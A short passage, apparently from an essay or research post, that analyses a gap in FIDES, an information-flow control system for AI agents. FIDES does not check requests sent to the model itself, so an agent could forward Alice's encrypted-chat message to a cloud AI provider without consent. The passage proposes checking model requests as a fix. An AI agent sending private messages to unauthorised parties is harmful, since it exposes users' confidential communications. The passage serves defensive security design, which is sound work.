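FIDES also normally checks data when the agent calls a tool, but not when the agent sends text to a model. Costa and colleagues assume that no attacker can observe what the model receives, which is reasonable for a business that already trusts its cloud provider with its email. But in an encrypted chat, the provider is one of the parties Alice wanted to keep out, and FIDES could send her whole message to a cloud model without asking anyone.

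A developer could close this gap by also checking requests to the model and treating the company that runs it as another reader. Alice's messages list only Alice and Bob as readers, so the agent would have to process them on Bob's phone or get his permission to send them elsewhere. Without such a policy, FIDES could keep all of Alice's messages from Mallory and still let the AI company receive them.
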